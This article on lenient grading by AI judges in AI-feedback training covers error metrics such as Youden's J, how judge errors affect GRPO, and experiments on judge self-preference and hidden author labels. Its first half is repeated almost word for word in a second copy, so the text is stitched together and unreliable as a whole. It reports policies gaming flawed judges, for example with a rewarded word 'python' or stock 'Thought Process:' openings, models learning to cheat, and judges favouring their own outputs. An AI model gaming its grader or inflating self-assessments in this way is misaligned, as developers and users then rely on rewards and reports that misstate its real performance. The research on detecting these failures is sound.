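# Countermeasures against lenient grading in AI-feedback pipelines

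## How AI grading works in training, and how leniency is measured

AI feedback is the practice of training one language model, called the policy, on grades from another, called the judge or grader. A chat model first learns to predict text and later learns from feedback on its answers. Human raters used to supply most of that feedback, but they are slow and costly, so developers have passed much of the work to models.

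AI judges err in both directions, but many tend toward leniency, which means passing flawed work or scoring it higher than a trusted reference, such as a group of human experts, would. Leniency matters more in training than in ordinary testing because training makes a model produce more of whatever earns good marks, including mistakes.

Researchers have tried to counter lenient grading by withholding the writer's identity from the judge, giving the judge written criteria, using a different judge or several judges, training models to look for flaws, and testing judges on work with deliberate errors. Nearly all of these methods can lower average scores. But telling a judge to grade harshly can also lower scores, and it may not make the judge any better at spotting mistakes. Comparing the methods therefore requires measuring how well a judge spots mistakes separately from how harshly it grades.

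### Where the grades enter

Developers use a model's grades to train the policy in three ways. In the oldest, a model judge takes the place of human raters. The judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers collect thousands of these choices as preference labels. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges in this role as scalable substitutes for human feedback. Developers can train the policy on the labels directly or use them to train a reward model, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as typically a language model modified to output a single score for a response instead of text.

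Filtering is a simpler method, in which a model writes many candidate answers, the judge grades each, and developers keep those above a cut-off as examples for the policy to imitate. Small amounts of bad material can matter here. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty grading in training, reports an experiment in which six models first learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began to cheat within 100 steps of later training, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

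In the third route, the grade is the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No one has to look at any individual answer, and the answers the judge scores keep changing as the policy learns.

### Three grading formats

A judge can score one answer by itself. A typical prompt, used by Li and colleagues, contains the instruction, the response, a description of each score from 1 to 5 and, optionally, a reference answer, and it asks for written feedback followed by a whole number. The score can depend on details of the prompt as well as on the answer. The group began its study after noticing, while grading a financial assistant, that adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In their tests on four datasets, listing the score descriptions from 5 to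 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed between 20% and 24% of GPT-4o's scores. On the two datasets that had reference answers, adding one marked as worth 5 points changed about 45% of the scores.

A model can be too lenient with the worst work and too severe with the best. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies score 597 clock drawings, which are used to screen for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 to 5. The models tended to give 1 to drawings that deserved 0, and 4 to drawings that deserved 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level, did not remove the pattern.

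Asking the judge to choose between two answers avoids part of the leniency problem, because a judge that is generous to both answers still has to pick one. But its choice can depend on the order in which the answers appear. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reversed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge, still reversed 14.7%. A choice also doesn't show whether the winner is good, since one answer wins even when both are wrong.

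The third format is a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted. The judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, and these verdicts are combined into a score. The error rates defined below therefore apply to each criterion.

### Catch rate, sound-pass rate and discrimination

Suppose a judge passes or rejects each piece of work, and a trusted reference has already sorted the work into sound and flawed. The judge's sound-pass rate is the share of sound work it passes, and its catch rate is the share of flawed work it rejects. If "positive" means sound, these are the true positive rate and the true negative rate.

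If g is the share of the work that is really sound, then:

pass rate = g × sound-pass rate + (1 − g) × (1 − catch rate)

The first term is the good work that passes, and the second is the bad work that passes. Score inflation is the pass rate minus g or, on a numerical scale, the judge's average score minus the reference's. Self-preference is greater leniency towards the judge's own outputs, or those of its model family, than towards other models' outputs. One can detect it by computing the two rates separately for each author.

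In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty programs and found sound-pass rates mostly above 96% and catch rates mostly below 25%. If half of the work is sound, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% passes 48 of every 50 sound pieces and 37.5 of every 50 flawed ones, or 85.5% of everything. Using this judge to filter training examples would therefore reduce the flawed share only from 50% to about 44%.

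If 92.5% of the work is sound instead, which is close to the real proportion in Jain and colleagues' data, the same judge agrees with the reference on about 91% of items while still missing three flaws in four. A judge that passed everything would agree on 92.5%. Score inflation also almost disappears, because the judge's pass rate of 94.4% is only about two points above the true share of sound work. These results differ from the previous case only because the mix of work has changed.

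This is why accuracy is a poor guide, and why the rest of the literature leans on a combination of the two rates:

discrimination = sound-pass rate + catch rate − 1

The result runs from −1 to 1. A judge that passes everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss scores zero. The judge in the example scores 0.21. Medical statisticians have used this quantity, called Youden's J, since 1950. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that it should be the standard for choosing judges, partly because it does not depend on g. They also derive that if a judge has the same error rates for two models, the measured difference in their success rates is the true difference multiplied by J. With the judge above, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 2.1.

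The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. In one case, two judges checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, and 8.3% of the responses were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first had a higher J (0.61 against 0.49), which is the share of violations caught plus the share of harmless responses cleared, minus 1. In a simulation of 100,000 such choices, picking by J found the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for picking by accuracy. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it leads to the same picks as J.

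### Stricter is not the same as better

A developer can make a judge less lenient in two ways. The first is to raise the passing score, for example from 6 to 8 on a scale of 1 to 10, which fails more flawed work but also more sound work. A harsher prompt may have much the same effect. The second is to improve the judge's ability to distinguish flawed work from sound work, so that it catches more flaws without rejecting more sound work.

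The table compares both with the judge from the example when half of the work is sound. The figures in its second and third rows are invented for illustration.

| Judge | Sound-pass rate | Catch rate | Discrimination | Pass rate | Flawed share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 25% | 0.21 | 85.5% | 44% |
| Higher bar | 60% | 61% | 0.21 | 49.5% | 39% |
| Better discrimination | 96% | 60% | 0.56 | 68% | 29% |

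The second judge's pass rate is within half a point of the true rate, but only because it rejects two-fifths of the sound work. The share of flawed work among what it passes has barely fallen, though someone looking only at the average would think its leniency had been fixed. The third judge is much more useful, even though it still inflates scores by 18 points.

In practice, a judge's J varies somewhat with its threshold. An ROC curve plots the share of sound work passed against the share of flawed work passed at every possible threshold, and J is the height of a point on that curve above the diagonal line of pure chance. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold with the highest J, using labelled examples kept apart from those that later test the judge. Changing a badly placed threshold can therefore improve J, but it cannot raise the curve itself.

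In practice, the two kinds of change often occur together. Of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest, with the highest catch rate (53.5%) and the lowest sound-pass rate (83.8%). It was also better at telling flawed work from sound work, with a discrimination of about 0.37, well above the 0.21 in the example. Yet on data that are 92.5% sound, its accuracy would be about 82%, lower than that of the judge that misses three-quarters of flaws.

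The idea of splitting a judge's errors in this way goes back at least to Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), whose *Judging the Judges* gave the first definition of "leniency bias" in this literature. They had models mark answers to 400 trivia questions, with the correct answers supplied, and compared the marks with those of human annotators. They then imagined each judge as doing one of two things. With probability P_c it applies the marking criteria properly and reaches the right verdict. Otherwise it guesses, and the guess is "correct" with probability P_+. That second number is the leniency bias, and a value above 0.5 means that the judge, when it is lost, leans towards passing. Solving for the two unknowns gives:

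P_c = sound-pass rate + catch rate − 1

P_+ = (1 − catch rate) / (1 − P_c)

P_c is another name for discrimination. Ten of the eleven models with reported estimates had a P_+ between 0.69 and 0.99. Llama 2 70B had a P_+ of 0.99, meaning it passed nearly every answer it could not assess.

Under this model, the average mark exceeds the truth only if P_+ is greater than the share of answers that are correct, so a judge that counts as lenient can still underrate a strong candidate model. GPT-4 Turbo, with a P_+ of 0.69, gave seven of the nine candidate models slightly lower totals than the humans did. The estimate for JudgeLM-7B also looks doubtful, because its P_+ of 0.19 implies severity, yet in the same paper's score card it gave eight of the nine models higher scores than the humans did. The distinction between a judge's skill and its tendency to be lenient or severe has lasted better than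 the use of P_+ to measure that tendency.

### When leniency harms training

When a judge filters examples using a fixed cut-off, any leniency lets more flawed examples through, even if the judge adds the same two points to every score. Training on preference labels is less affected, because adding two points to both answers' scores doesn't change which one is preferred.

Reinforcement learning usually resembles the second case. The most common algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, perhaps eight. The judge gives each a reward r, and the algorithm turns the reward into an "advantage":

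A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The policy then becomes more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that the group replaces the separate value network that PPO, an older method, used to estimate expected reward.

Suppose four answers deserve 3, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a judge adds one point to each, giving 4, 6, 7 and 9. The mean also rises by one, so each score's difference from the mean stays the same. Because the policy learns from these differences, it learns the same thing it would have learned from accurate grades. This holds even if the judge is more lenient on poems than on proofs, as long as it shifts the scores of all answers to the same prompt by the same amount. One form of self-preference, a flat bonus for the policy's model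 family, also cancels because all the answers in a group come from the same policy.

But scores are capped at 10. If a judge adds four points to each answer, the grades become 7, 9, 10 and 10, so the best answer no longer beats the second best. If it adds seven, all four answers get 10, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Such ties happen easily with pass-or-fail grades. If the model's answers to a prompt are sound half the time, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge with rates of 96% and 25% will pass all eight answers in about 29% of groups. A perfect judge would produce a tie in fewer than 1% of groups. Correct grades can also tie when a prompt is too easy or too hard, and some versions of GRPO discard tied groups.

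Grading errors can also fall at random within a group of answers. In Gupta and Joshi's algebra, the expected reward of an answer is then the rate at which flawed work passes, plus J if the answer is sound. Subtracting the group average removes the first term, which is the constant part of the leniency, but the difference between sound and flawed answers is still only J times its proper size. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect over a whole training run. When J is positive, the policy's share of bad answers falls towards zero. When J is zero it drifts, and when J is negative the policy gets steadily worse. A positive J mainly affects the speed of training, which takes roughly twice as many steps at 0.5 as with perfect grades. By the same rule of thumb, the judge with a J of 0.21 would need nearly five times as many.

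When they corrupted the grades of a small model learning to write Python, the turning point appeared at zero, as predicted. In other respects, the theory underestimates the harm from grading errors. Gupta and Joshi note that with J held at 0.3, the model in those experiments finished at 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful rejections and at 14.6 when most were wrongful passes, compared with 20.8 with clean grades. Leniency thus did somewhat more harm than severity at the same J. They also cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of its rewards flipped, although under the theory a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. When training has a fixed budget, or a penalty for straying from the original model, random errors lower the final result as well as delaying it.

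Leniency does the most damage when it depends on something in the answer. If the judge in the four-answer example adds four points only to answers that open with a confident phrase, an answer worth 3 that does so gets 7 and beats the answer worth 6, so the policy learns to use the phrase. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which a faulty checker passed any answer containing the word "python", and the model's success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. In another study, the judge gave undue credit to stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A flaw in the judge is harmless in this sense only until the policy happens to find it. One planted weakness that worked only half of the time was never exploited.

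How much grading error a group can tolerate also depends on how much its answers differ in true quality. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that a judge's noise affects GRPO when it is large relative to the true reward gaps within a group. When a well-trained policy produces answers that are all about equally good, a small quirk in the judge may decide which one scores highest. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that comparison within a group undervalues correct answers to hard prompts even when there is no grading error.

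### Suspected causes

Nobody has settled why AI judges tend to be lenient, and not all of them are. Gupta and Joshi cite one language-model checker that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. They also cite a specialised reward model, tested on different data, that passed 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Three explanations for leniency recur.

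The first is flattery. Developers tune chat models on feedback from people, who tend to like agreeable answers, and a habit of agreeing may carry over when the model grades. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes sycophancy among the twelve biases it tests and reports that even strong judges remain highly susceptible to several of them, but this doesn't show whether the feedback data caused the weakness. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites evidence that feedback training can also make human evaluators more likely to accept a model's wrong answers.

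## How AI grading works in training, and how leniency is measured

AI feedback means training one language model on grades from another. A chat model first learns to predict text, then learns from feedback on its answers. Human raters used to supply most of that feedback, but they are slow and expensive, so developers have passed much of the work to models. The model that grades is called the judge or grader, and the model that learns from the grades is called the policy.

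AI judges can be too harsh or too generous, but many tend toward leniency, meaning that they pass flawed work or score it above a trusted reference, such as scores from a group of human experts. Leniency matters more in training than in ordinary testing because training makes whatever earns a good mark more frequent, including mistakes.

Researchers have tried to counter lenient grading by hiding the author's identity from the judge, giving the judge written criteria, using a different judge or several judges, training models to look for flaws, and testing judges on deliberately flawed work. Many of these methods can lower average scores, but so can telling a judge to grade harshly, which may not make it any better at finding mistakes. Comparing the methods therefore requires measuring harshness separately from the ability to find mistakes.

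### Where the grades enter

One method uses an AI judge to compare answers, as human raters have done. The judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers collect thousands of these choices as preference labels. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges in this role as scalable substitutes for human feedback. Developers can train the policy directly on the labels or use them to train a reward model, which is typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026).

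Filtering is simpler. A model writes many candidate answers, the judge grades each, and developers keep those graded above a cut-off as examples for the policy to imitate. Even a small amount of bad material in these examples can matter. In *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of faulty grading in training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report an experiment in which six models first learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began to cheat within 100 steps of later training, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

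The grade can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read any of the answers, and the kinds of answers the judge scores keep changing as the policy learns.

### Three grading formats

A judge can score a single answer without comparing it to others. Li and colleagues used a typical prompt, which contains the instruction, the response, a description of each score from 1 to 5 and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge is asked to write feedback followed by a whole number. These scores can change with details of the prompt. The group began its study after noticing, while grading a financial assistant, that adding one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. In their tests on four datasets, listing the score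 descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed between 20% and 24% of GPT-4o's scores. On the two datasets that had reference answers, adding one worth 5 points changed more than 45% of the scores.

Grading error can also vary with the quality of the work. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models from three companies score 597 clock drawings, which are used to screen for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 to 5. The models tended to be lenient with the worst drawings, giving 1 to those that deserved 0, and severe with the best, giving 4 to those that deserved 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level, did not remove the pattern.

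Asking the judge to choose between two answers avoids part of this problem, because being equally lenient toward both doesn't favor either one. But the order of the answers can affect the verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reversed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge, still reversed 14.7%. A choice also doesn't show whether the winner is good, since one answer wins even when both are wrong.

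With a rubric, the judge grades against a written list of criteria, often weighted, and the results add up to a score. Each criterion gets its own verdict, so the error rates defined below apply to each one separately.

### Catch rate, sound-pass rate and discrimination

Suppose a judge either passes or rejects each piece of work, and a trusted reference has already sorted the work into sound and flawed. The judge's sound-pass rate is the share of sound work it passes, and its catch rate is the share of flawed work it rejects. These are also called the true positive rate and the true negative rate, if "positive" means sound.

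If g is the share of the work that is really sound, then:

pass rate = g × sound-pass rate + (1 − g) × (1 − catch rate)

The first term is the good work that passes, and the second is the bad work that passes. Score inflation is the pass rate minus g or, on a numerical scale, the judge's average score minus the reference's. Self-preference is greater leniency towards outputs from the judge itself or its model family than towards those from other models. Computing the two rates separately for each author can reveal it.

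In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' faulty programs, and found sound-pass rates mostly above 96% and catch rates mostly below 25%. If a judge had rates of exactly 96% and 25%, and half of the work it graded was sound, then out of every 100 pieces it would pass 48 of the 50 sound ones and an average of 37.5 of the 50 flawed ones, or 85.5% of the total. A developer who used this judge to filter training examples would reduce the flawed share only from 50% to about 44%.

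Now keep the same judge but let 92.5% of the work be sound, which is close to the real proportion in Jain and colleagues' data. The judge agrees with the reference on about 91% of items, even though it still misses three flaws in four. A judge that passed everything would agree more often, on 92.5% of items. Score inflation has also almost vanished, because the pass rate is 94.4%, only about two points above the true share of sound work.

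Accuracy is therefore a poor guide. A better one combines the two rates:

discrimination = sound-pass rate + catch rate − 1

The result runs from −1 to 1. A judge that passes everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores zero. The judge in the example scores 0.21. The measure comes from medical diagnostic testing, where it is called Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that it should be the standard for choosing judges. One reason they give is that J does not depend on g. They also show that if two models differ in their true success rates, a judge with the same error rates for both will report that difference multiplied by J. The judge above would report a real gap of 10 points as 2.1 points.

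They describe a case from their own work in which the choice of measure determines which judge looks better. Two judges checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, which made up 8.3% of the set. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. Judge B had the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but Judge A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49). In a simulation of 100,000 such choices, selecting by balanced accuracy, which is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, picked out the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

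### Stricter is not the same as better

There are two ways to make a judge less lenient. The first is to raise the passing score, for example from 6 to 8 on a scale of 1 to 10, which fails more flawed work but also more sound work. A harsher prompt may have much the same effect. The second is to make the judge better at telling flawed work from sound work, so that it catches more flaws without rejecting more sound work.

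The table compares both with the judge from the example, assuming half of the work is sound. The error rates in the second and third rows are invented for illustration.

| Judge | Sound-pass rate | Catch rate | Discrimination | Pass rate | Flawed share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 25% | 0.21 | 85.5% | 44% |
| Higher bar | 60% | 61% | 0.21 | 49.5% | 39% |
| Better discrimination | 96% | 60% | 0.56 | 68% | 29% |

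The judge with better discrimination is much more useful than the one with the higher bar, even though it still inflates the pass rate by 18 points. The judge with the higher bar has a pass rate within half a point of the truth, so its leniency would seem fixed to anyone who looked only at the average. But it rejects two-fifths of the sound work, and the share of flawed work among what it passes is only slightly lower than before.

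For real judges, J varies somewhat with the threshold for passing work. An ROC curve plots the share of sound work that passes against the share of flawed work that passes at every possible threshold, and J is the height of a point on that curve above the diagonal line that represents pure chance. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold with the highest J, using labelled examples kept apart from those that later test the judge. Changing a badly placed threshold can therefore bring a real gain, but it only moves the judge to a different point on the same curve.

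In practice the two kinds of change often occur together. Of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, and the lowest sound-pass rate, 83.8%. It was stricter than the others, but its discrimination was also well above that of the example, at about 0.37 compared with 0.21. On data that are 92.5% sound, its accuracy would be about 82%, lower than that of the judge that misses three flaws in four.

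The idea of splitting a judge's errors in this way goes back at least to Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), whose *Judging the Judges* gave the first definition of "leniency bias" in judges. They had models mark answers to 400 trivia questions against a list of correct answers, and compared the marks with those of human annotators. They then imagined each judge as doing one of two things. With probability Pc it applies the marking criteria properly and reaches the right verdict. Otherwise it guesses, and the guess is "correct" with probability P+. That second number is the leniency bias, and a value above 0.5 means that the judge, when it is lost, leans towards passing. Solving for the two unknowns gives:

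Pc = sound-pass rate + catch rate − 1

P+ = (1 − catch rate) / (1 − Pc)

Pc measures discrimination, which is a grader's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. P+ is the probability that the grader passes an answer when it cannot determine whether the answer is correct. Of the eleven models with reported estimates, ten had a P+ between 0.69 and 0.99. Llama 2 70B had a P+ of 0.99, so it passed almost every answer it could not resolve.

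Under this model, a judge's average mark is too high only if P+ exceeds the share of answers that are actually correct, so a judge classed as lenient can still underrate a strong candidate. GPT-4 Turbo, with a P+ of 0.69, gave seven of the nine candidate models slightly lower totals than the humans did. The estimate for JudgeLM-7B also looks doubtful. Its P+ of 0.19 implies severity, but in the same paper's score card it gave eight of the nine models higher scores than the humans did. The distinction between a judge's skill and its lean has held up better than this way of measuring the lean.

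### When leniency harms training

Filtering uses a fixed cut-off, so any leniency does damage. A judge that adds two points to every score lets more flawed examples through. Preference labels are less affected, because adding two points to both answers doesn't change which one scores higher.

Reinforcement learning often shares this protection. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, perhaps eight. The judge gives each a reward r, and the algorithm turns the reward into an "advantage":

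A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The policy then shifts towards answers with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that this comparison within the group replaces the separate value network used in PPO, an older method.

Suppose four answers deserve 3, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. A judge that adds one point to each gives 4, 6, 7 and 9. The mean rises by one, but each answer's difference from the mean stays the same, so the policy learns what it would have learned from accurate grades. The same holds if the judge scores poems too high and proofs too low, as long as it shifts all answers to the same prompt by the same amount. One form of self-preference, a flat bonus for the policy's model family, also cancels because all the answers in a group come from the same policy.

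But scores are capped at 10. Add four points to each answer and the grades become 7, 9, 10 and 10, so the best answer no longer scores higher than the second best. Add seven and all four get 10. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens easily with pass-or-fail grades. If half of the model's answers to a prompt are sound, the judge with rates of 96% and 25% will pass every answer in about 29% of groups of eight, assuming that its errors are independent. A perfect judge would produce a tie in fewer than 1% of groups. On easier or harder prompts, ties are common even with correct grades, and some versions of GRPO discard the tied groups.

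Random grading errors within a group weaken the training signal rather than cancelling out. Gupta and Joshi show that an answer's expected reward is the rate at which flawed work passes, plus J if the answer is sound. Subtracting the group average removes the constant part, and the difference between sound and flawed answers shrinks to J times what it would be with perfect grades. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect over a whole training run. When J is positive, the policy's share of bad answers falls towards zero. When J is zero, it drifts, and when J is negative, the policy gets steadily worse. A positive J mainly affects the speed of training. At 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect grades. By the same rule of thumb, it would take nearly five times as many with a judge whose J is 0.21.

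When they corrupted the grades of a small model learning to write Python, they found the predicted turning point at zero. But the theory underestimates the harm from grading errors in other respects. Gupta and Joshi note that with J held at 0.3, the model finished at 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful rejections and at 14.6 when most were wrongful passes, against 20.8 with clean grades. Leniency thus did somewhat more harm than severity at the same J. They also cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed after researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, although the theory predicts that a J of 0.4 would only slow it down. And when training has a fixed budget, or a penalty for straying from the original model, random errors can lower the final result as well as delay it.

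Leniency does the most damage when it depends on something in the answer. If the judge in the four-answer example adds four points only to answers that open with a confident phrase, an answer that deserves a 3 can get a 7 and beat the one that deserves a 6. The policy then learns to use the phrase. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's success rate ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. In another study, the judge overrated stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". Such a flaw does this kind of harm only if the policy comes across it often enough and is reliably rewarded for using it. In the controlled experiment, the policy never exploited a trigger that worked only half of the time.

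*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a judge's noise affects GRPO when it is large relative to the true gaps in reward within a group. When the answers are all about equally good, a small error in the judge's scores may decide which one ranks highest. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that comparison within a group undervalues correct answers to hard prompts even without grading errors.

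### Suspected causes

No one has established why judges tend to be lenient, and some are not. Gupta and Joshi cite one language-model checker that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. They also cite a specialised reward model, tested on different data, that passed 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

One possible cause of lenient grading is sycophancy. Developers tune chat models on feedback from people, who tend to like agreeable answers, and a model may stay agreeable when it grades. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes sycophancy among the twelve biases in its benchmark and reports that even strong judges remain highly susceptible to several of the twelve. This is evidence that judges are biased, but it doesn't establish whether the feedback data caused the bias.

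Judges may also prefer their own writing because it is familiar. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites work showing that judges prefer text of low perplexity, meaning text they find easy to predict. A model's own writing is predictable to it almost by definition, so this would explain self-preference even if the judge doesn't recognise its own work. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey, lists a related effect called preference leakage, in which a judge favours models that learned from its outputs. The survey treats the cause of self-preference as an open question.

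The simplest explanation for lenient grading is that the judge often cannot check the work, and this explanation has more direct evidence than the others. In Thakur and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, an error that is easy to spot by checking the reference answer, but only 34% of answers that were too vague. Weaker judges in the test recognised roughly as many correct answers as stronger ones, but far fewer wrong answers.

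The difficulty also grows as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report that the catch rate of a judge working without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded grew stronger. All the formulas above treat the two rates as fixed, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* warns that choosing a judge by J depends on the same assumption. Rates measured on the policy's early answers may poorly predict the rates on its later ones, so developers have to remeasure them during training.

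## Removing author labels and stated consequences from the judge's prompt

A judge needs the task, the work and the marking criteria, but its prompt often contains more. The prompt may name the model that wrote the work, say that the judge wrote it, or state what will happen to the author if the grade is low. The work may also come with a message in which the author reports success. A judge that takes any of this into account can give identical answers different grades. The simplest countermeasure is to delete this extra information from the prompt.

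### What to delete, and how

Model names usually come from the judge's prompt template, where developers can replace them with neutral tags such as "Response A". Developers also have to search the answers for names, because a chatbot's answer sometimes includes its own.

An explicit statement or the layout of the conversation can signal to a judge that an answer is its own. In self-refinement, for instance, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. If this happens in one conversation, the draft sits among the model's own earlier messages. Pasting the draft into a new conversation as text from an unnamed source removes that cue.

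Statements about consequences usually appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the material it grades. A developer might include one to stress that the grading matters. The judge can apply its criteria without being told what the grade is for, so the developer can cut the statement.

The author's claims of success are harder to remove because they are part of what the author produced. A coding agent typically finishes with a summary of what it changed and whether the tests passed. Developers can withhold the summary and show the judge the changed code and the results of tests they ran themselves. This doesn't work when the user asked for the summary, since the judge then has to grade it. Self-praise matters most when a policy learns during training that praising its own work raises its grade. The experiments below cover names, self-labels and consequences,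 but don't measure how much an author's claims of success raise its grade.

### Names of models

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, tested how model names affect a judge's evaluations. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote blog posts of about 200 words for the same ten titles. Each model then picked the best post for each title and rated all thirty posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models did this with no names, with the right names and with two sets of wrong names.

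Gemini's votes on its own posts changed the most. It picked them as best 45.3% of the time when they were unlabeled, 11.3% when they were labeled as its own and 51.4% when they were labeled as Claude's. Claude picked its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's. Ratings changed much less than votes, by 12 percentage points at most. One would expect this if the posts were close in quality, because a small change in ratings is then enough to change which post comes first.

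A difference in reputation between the model names fits the figures better than Saraf and colleagues' explanation that the judges favoured posts they took to be their own. Gemini marked its own posts down when they carried its name. Claude gave its own posts 54.2% of its votes when they carried ChatGPT's name, more than when they carried none. The study used only ten titles and the paper contains no significance tests, so the exact sizes deserve little trust. Still, some of the swings are very large for a change of one word.

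Real names therefore mix two possible biases. A judge may favour itself, or it may have learned from its training data to favour some models over others. Telling these apart requires a label that distinguishes "you" from "someone else" without naming anyone.

### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), at the South Korean university KAIST, used such a label in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. To prevent judges from recognising their own writing style, they also gave the judges no prose written by any of the models. They started with 200 ready-made story constraints, each a one-sentence description of an event, style, character or setting. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 constraints that would be useful for writing a single story. Each model did this 30 times, which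 produced 300 sets.

The sets still partly revealed which model had chosen them, even though every sentence came from the same pool. A simple classifier that compared each set with the most similar other sets identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A judge biased toward familiar choices could therefore still have favored some sets over others.

The same ten models then acted as judges and scored each set from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, dimensionality (how much the constraints depend on one another), and tellability (whether the story would have a point worth telling).

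In the first round, the judges saw no labels. Each judge scored every set three times, for a total of 9,000 gradings. Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average than other models' sets, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's sets among the best, so much of Kimi's apparent self-preference may have been accurate grading. Grok 4.3 scored its own sets 0.67 points lower than the rest, and the smaller of two Qwen models scored its own 0.90 points lower.

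To separate bias from quality, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression of this form:

score = constant + b × own + severity of the judge + quality of the selector + quality of the set

Here "own" is 1 if the judge chose the set and 0 otherwise, so b is the self-preference that remains after allowing for harsh or generous judges and for good or bad selectors. With all ten judges, b was 0.18 points. However, two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely varied their scores. On every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring numbers. Such a judge can distort the estimate, because if it gives every set a 6 and the other judges rate its own sets lower, its 6 for those sets will look like favouritism. Without the two judges, b fell to 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Originality was the only criterion that still showed an effect,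 and there judges scored their own sets 0.13 points lower.

Removing judges after seeing their scores is open to criticism, so the group also ran a version that kept all ten and let self-preference differ from judge to judge. The average was again 0.18, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44, and the judges varied widely around the average. The ten judges had no clear common tendency to favour their own sets, but individual judges may have leaned one way or the other, so this result does not show that self-preference disappeared.

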